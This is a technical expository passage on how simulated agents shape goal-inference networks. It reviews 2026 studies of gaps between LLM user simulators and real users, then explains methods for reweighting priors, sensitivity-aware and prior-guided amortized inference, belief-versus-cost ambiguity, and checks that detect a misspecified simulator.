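Two studies from 2026 measured how much simulated users differ from real ones in longer interactions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or shop in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The people and the simulators dealt with the same AI agent and received written instructions about what the customer wanted, so they had the same goals but differed in how they pursued them.

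The simulated customers were more polite and forthcoming than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29%. Simulators tended to provide all the details at once and to try another approach when something went wrong, whereas people were more likely to complain. The agent completed 64% of tasks with people and up to 78% with simulators. A network trained on such customers would get few examples of people who leave out details, such as an order number, and then get annoyed.

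Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of a simulator's similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. To correct the differences, they wrote a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini became more like people in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real chatbot users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They used 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user made requests, responded and gave background information, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers then measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across these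 clusters, on a scale where 0 means the distributions are identical.

On coding, the best simulator scored 0.25, while two groups of real users differed by only 0.03. The gap was larger on writing. Most simulators behaved similarly, so adding more of them to a population may add little variety. But a mixture of two that behaved differently was closer to real users than either was alone.

Fitting a simulator to people in one setting did not make it realistic in another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate users, did about as well as the best simulators in the coding conversations. In the customer-service tasks of Zhou and colleagues, it scored 46.9, the lowest of the 16 simulators in their main results. The two studies used different measures, but a designer who saw only the first result would have had good reason to trust this simulator.

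Mehri and colleagues took each simulated user's goal from a description that GPT-4o had written after reading the real conversation. If someone asked for one thing and accepted another, GPT-4o had to infer whether the person had changed their mind, settled for less or asked for the wrong thing at the start. A goal head trained on these descriptions would learn to make such inferences the way GPT-4o does.

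## Revealing and changing the assumptions after training

A designer who doubts the assumptions behind a goal-inference network can always simulate different agents and train a new network. The designer can also find some of the assumptions, and change a few of them, without starting again.

### Checks that need no new method

The simplest step is to publish the simulator with all its settings. Doering and colleagues published nearly all of their settings, which made it possible to compare their network with a fixed list of closed places.

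Another check is to query the network before it has observed anything. Ideally, a goal head then outputs the simulator's prior over goals, and a behaviour head outputs the average of what all the simulated agents would do. Rabinowitz and colleagues tried this on a ToMnet trained on goal-seeking agents. Without past episodes, its forecasts showed no overall preference for any object, but they were still better than chance because all the agents move alike in some parts of a maze. This ToMnet had trained with zero to ten past episodes, so it had already seen empty histories. Doering and colleagues always gave their network ten earlier walks, so its response to an empty history would depend on how its layers generalise.

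An empty query doesn't show which goals go with which planners. Three of the earlier café populations had the same shares of goals and habits but combined them differently, so an ideal goal head would start at 50% for all three and give different reports only once given a walk. It therefore helps to also feed the network invented behaviour, such as the same detour ten times in a row. Habits were probably rare in the training population if the reported preference climbs towards 100% with each repetition, and common if it levels off early.

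The third check is to train networks on different populations of agents and show them the same behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues did this with their random agents, and the two networks predicted an agent's next move differently after seeing the same past episode. When networks infer goals, the difference between their reports shows how much of the answer comes from the designer's choice of training population. Random initial weights can also make networks disagree, so a careful comparison needs several networks per population, each trained separately.

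### Reweighting

Some changes to the population need no new training run, only a multiplication. Let θ stand for everything the simulator draws about an agent, here its reward function and its planner, and let t be the observed trajectory. Then

p_new(θ | t) ∝ p_old(θ | t) × p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)

The old posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the old prior. Dividing by the old prior leaves the likelihood. Multiplying that by the new prior and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the new posterior.

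In the nearest-object example, an agent takes a blue object that is also the nearest one. A share g of the population always takes the nearest object, and every agent has one of four favourites. Suppose the network was trained with g = 0.2, but a user thinks 0.5 is more realistic.

| Kind of agent | Old prior | Old posterior | New prior ÷ old prior | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers blue, goes to its favourite | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
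| Prefers blue, takes the nearest | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Prefers another object, goes to its favourite | 0.60 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Prefers another object, takes the nearest | 0.15 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.60 |

The probability that the agent prefers blue is the sum of the first two rows. It falls from 0.63 to 0.40, the value a new network trained with g at 0.5 would ideally output.

This calculation needs the joint posterior over goals and planners, but a goal head outputs only the 0.63, which is already averaged over planners. To correct that number, the user would need to know that nearest-takers account for a fifth of it and for all of the remaining 0.37. The network's output contains neither fact, so the user can no longer change the assumption about planners.

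Adding a separate planner head would not solve the problem. In this example, it would give a 50% chance that the agent is a nearest-taker. Multiplying the two heads' outputs treats goal and planner as independent given the behaviour, so reweighting the planners would leave the goal probability at 0.63. The correction works only because an agent that prefers another object must be a nearest-taker to have behaved this way, and separate heads do not capture that dependence.

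A plain goal head still allows changes to the prior over goals, as long as each planner's share among agents with a given favourite stays the same. Raising the proportion of agents that prefer blue from 25% to 40%, for example, raises the reported probability of blue from 0.63 to 0.77.

### Networks that take the assumptions as an input

If a user is likely to want different assumptions, the designer can make them an input to the network. Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, do this in three steps. For each training example they first draw a setting C, which specifies the prior, the likelihood or both. They then simulate a case under that setting. Finally, they train the network to minimise the average of

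−log q(θ | data, C)

After training, the user chooses C and gets the matching posterior at once.

In the nearest-object example, C would be the share g, drawn separately for each training example. An ideal goal head would learn to output 1/(1 + 3g) for any share the user entered. It would average over planners separately for each setting, so it would not need a joint posterior.

Elsemüller and colleagues tested the method on three problems. For the early spread of COVID-19, they raised the prior to a power between 0.5 and 2, which widens or narrows it. With 16,384 simulations, the average error was 5.53, compared with 5.42 for a network trained on one fixed prior. They estimated that checking 1,000 priors would take 26 minutes, whereas training a separate network for each would take almost four days. Their estimate of when global warming will reach 1.5°C depended on which climate model they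 selected but hardly at all on the prior. The third problem was choosing among four models of how people gather evidence before making a decision.

The main limit is that the designer has to anticipate which assumptions users will want to change. Elsemüller and colleagues point out that training has to include the prior and likelihood settings. A network trained with g as an input can't show a user the effect of changing an assumption about habits.

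Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, take this approach much further. Their network, CogFormerV2, receives the data along with a description of the decision model, including which family the model belongs to, which of its parameters are fixed and which features of the experiment affect them. After about a day of training on a single graphics processor, the network covers more than 14.6 billion such combinations from three families of models. Changing the description changes the assumed process behind the choices, as changing the planner does in goal inference.

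A fourth family required more training. Before this training, CogFormerV2 could partly recover the family's parameters, but its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. In one example, another 12.8 million simulations reduced the error from 0.228 to 0.171. Across the benchmark designs for this family, the error was still 0.134, compared with 0.076 for networks trained on a single design. Huang and colleagues also warn that fitting many models quickly doesn't show whether any of them describes the person correctly.

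### Changing the prior of a finished network

When a network covers only a few goals and planners, a user can reweight its output by hand, as in the table. Other networks describe an agent with many continuous numbers and return random samples from the posterior instead of a list of probabilities. A user can still weight each sample by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, but this works badly if the two priors differ greatly.

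Suppose only one in 1,000 training agents was a nearest-taker, and the user wants to assume that half are. Out of 1,000 posterior samples for the agent that took the nearest blue object, about four will be nearest-takers. After reweighting, these four carry 80% of the weight. The correct probability that the agent prefers blue is 0.40, but the estimate will be 0.20 if none of the four prefers blue and 0.60 if two of them do.

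Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *PriorGuide*, avoid this by changing how the samples are produced. Their method applies to diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from data. To draw a posterior sample, such a model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. At each step the network supplies a *score*, the direction in which the probability of the current noisy value θ_s rises fastest. PriorGuide adds a second term that pulls towards the new prior:

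new score = old score + ∇ log E[r(θ) | θ_s, t]

Here r is the new prior divided by the old one, and the expectation is an average over the clean values θ that could have produced the noisy one. This expectation is too hard to compute exactly, so Yang and colleagues approximate the distribution of clean values by a bell curve and r by a mixture of bell curves. Users can make the samples more accurate by adding correction steps, but sampling time increases proportionally.

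The PriorGuide paper tests its method on six problems, including a model of radio signals and a model of how people combine information from different senses. One measure was a classifier's accuracy at telling the method's samples from samples of the true posterior, where 0.5 is ideal and 1 is the worst score. With narrow new priors on the radio problem, PriorGuide scored 0.55, compared with 0.95 for the unadapted network. With broader new priors on the senses problem, it scored 0.88, no better than the unadapted network's 0.86.

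Zhao, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *Spectra*, replace the approximation with an exact formula for certain changes of prior. The ratio of the priors must have the form

r(θ) ∝ exp(a·θ − κ‖θ‖²/2)

where the vector a shifts the prior and the number κ narrows or widens it equally in all directions. Multiplying a bell curve of noise by this factor gives another bell curve with a different centre and width. The new score at a noisy value z, with noise variance τ, therefore comes from querying the old network at a different point and noise level:

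new score(z, τ) = [a − κz + old score((z + τa)/D, τ/D)] / D, with D = 1 + κτ

For other changes of prior, Zhao and colleagues add up several such factors. For each new observation, they have to estimate the weight of every factor before the fast sampling can begin.

The table gives classifier scores from their tests with narrow new priors.

| Method | Combining senses | Linear problem with ten parameters |
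|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 0.948 | 0.997 |
| Reweighted samples | 0.799 | 0.998 |
| PriorGuide | 0.575 | 0.526 |
| Spectra | 0.551 | 0.524 |

On the linear problem, reweighting the samples was no better than leaving the prior unchanged. Spectra was only slightly more accurate than PriorGuide on these two problems, but its sampling was 2.4 to 3.2 times faster in the timing tests. (Zhao and colleagues used a strengthened version of PriorGuide and their own choice of priors, so these scores are not comparable with those in the original paper.)

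Both methods require the new prior to stay within the range of the old one, and Yang and colleagues recommend theirs for up to about 20 parameters. None of the tests of sensitivity-aware inference, CogFormerV2, PriorGuide or Spectra involved inferring an agent's goals. PriorGuide and Spectra also add continuous noise to the parameters, so a designer using them for goal inference would have to describe planners with quantities such as the penalty for each step, not with labels such as "nearest-taker".

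### Goals and beliefs that look the same

A joint posterior can also show which assumptions the data cannot separate. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. Someone who keeps throwing short may believe that targets tend to be close, or may dislike overshooting more than undershooting, so the same throws could reflect what they believe or what they want.

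Straub and colleagues use a network only for the forward model. Its inputs are a person's beliefs, costs, perceptual uncertainty and what the person sees, and its output is the best action. The network is trained to minimise the person's own cost function, so nobody has to compute the best actions beforehand. An ordinary Bayesian sampling algorithm then uses the network to infer the person's parameters. Training took ten minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for 60 trials, such as throws, took ten seconds. The prior over these parameters is specified outside the network, so a researcher can change it without retraining, as long as the parameters stay within the range the network has learned.

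For a simulated person who undershot, the posterior included the true values but stretched along a line, from a person who expected close targets to one who avoided overshooting. Fixing either the belief or the cost at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate. Reporting only the most likely cost would have hidden this trade-off.

More trials of the same kind don't help much, but a different kind of trial can. Blurring the target makes people rely more on their prior beliefs, while their costs stay the same. In another simulation, with a cost for effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of blur gave good estimates of both belief and cost. Ninety trials at either level alone left more uncertainty and a stronger trade-off between the two estimates. In the café example, an observer could put up a sign saying that the near café is open. If the walker still goes to the far one,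 a false belief is no longer a good explanation.

The same ambiguity appeared in human data. For one participant who had to produce a given force, estimates of what the participant expected varied widely with the assumed cost function. All these models also assume that people choose the best action given their beliefs and costs. Straub and colleagues describe the method as inferring the assumptions under which the behaviour would have been optimal, so it cannot show that someone threw short out of habit.

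### Detecting unfamiliar agents

Reweighting assumes that the network's old output is a Bayesian posterior. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for amortized inference, the output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update when the data differ from the simulations. Multiplying it by a ratio of priors would then be meaningless. A user therefore needs to know first whether the observed agent resembles the simulated ones.

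Deistler and colleagues describe two checks that are possible even before training the inference network. One is to plot simple features of the simulated data, such as the length of each walk, and see whether the observed values fall within the simulated range. The other is to train a separate model to estimate how probable any given data are under the simulator. If the observation gets a much lower probability than the training samples, the simulator is probably wrong.

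Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, train part of the inference network to compress each dataset into a few numbers that roughly follow a bell curve. If the numbers for real data lie far from that curve, the user gets a warning. Inspecting the posterior is less reliable, because they found that wrong posteriors can look legitimate. In one experiment, the simulator left out the occasional slow responses of people whose minds wander. On data containing such responses, the network's posterior differed considerably from that of a standard sampling algorithm, although the two almost matched when the simulator was right.

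Elsemüller and colleagues compare several networks trained on the same simulations. In their study of human decisions, all 20 networks were nearly perfect on simulated data but disagreed strongly about the real data. A separate test confirmed that the real data were unlike the simulations. Someone who had trained only one network would have seen one definite answer and no sign of the disagreement.

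*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) proposes a statistical test of whether an agent observed over time fits an assumed model. At every step, the program samples actions from the model and scores how well the real and sampled actions fit it. If the real actions fit much worse than sampled ones usually do, the program rejects the model. The test combines several scores because a single one, such as how often each action occurs, can miss a mismatch. This kind of test would catch the walker who followed colleagues to lunch and went to the far café less often than someone who preferred it would.

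These alarms all work only if the unfamiliar agent behaves in an unfamiliar way. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) gives a counterexample from physics. The simulator produces pendulums that swing forever, while the real one slows down. In the summary the network uses, the slowing pendulum looks like an ordinary one with a smaller swing, so it may raise no alarm, and the network reports the wrong swing size. Similarly, a goal-inference network can report that an agent prefers the far café when the agent walks there out of habit.

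### Missing agents and wrong labels

Reweighting can't add agents that the simulator never produced. If the training population has no nearest-takers, their posterior probability is zero, and the ratio of the new prior to the old one is undefined, because it is 0.5 divided by 0. PriorGuide and Spectra have the same limit. Sensitivity-aware inference can vary only what the designer varied in training, and CogFormerV2 needed new simulations to learn a new family of models. An alarm may show that some kind of agent is missing, but the designer still has to work out which kind and simulate it.

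Wrong goal labels are harder to find because they don't affect behaviour. The joint posterior for the nearest-object example lets users apply their own label. Someone who thinks that nearest-takers have no favourite can leave the second row of that table out of the sum. But none of the checks can show whether to count that row, because every test of behaviour would give the same result for the populations of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the three designers whose simulated walks were identical.
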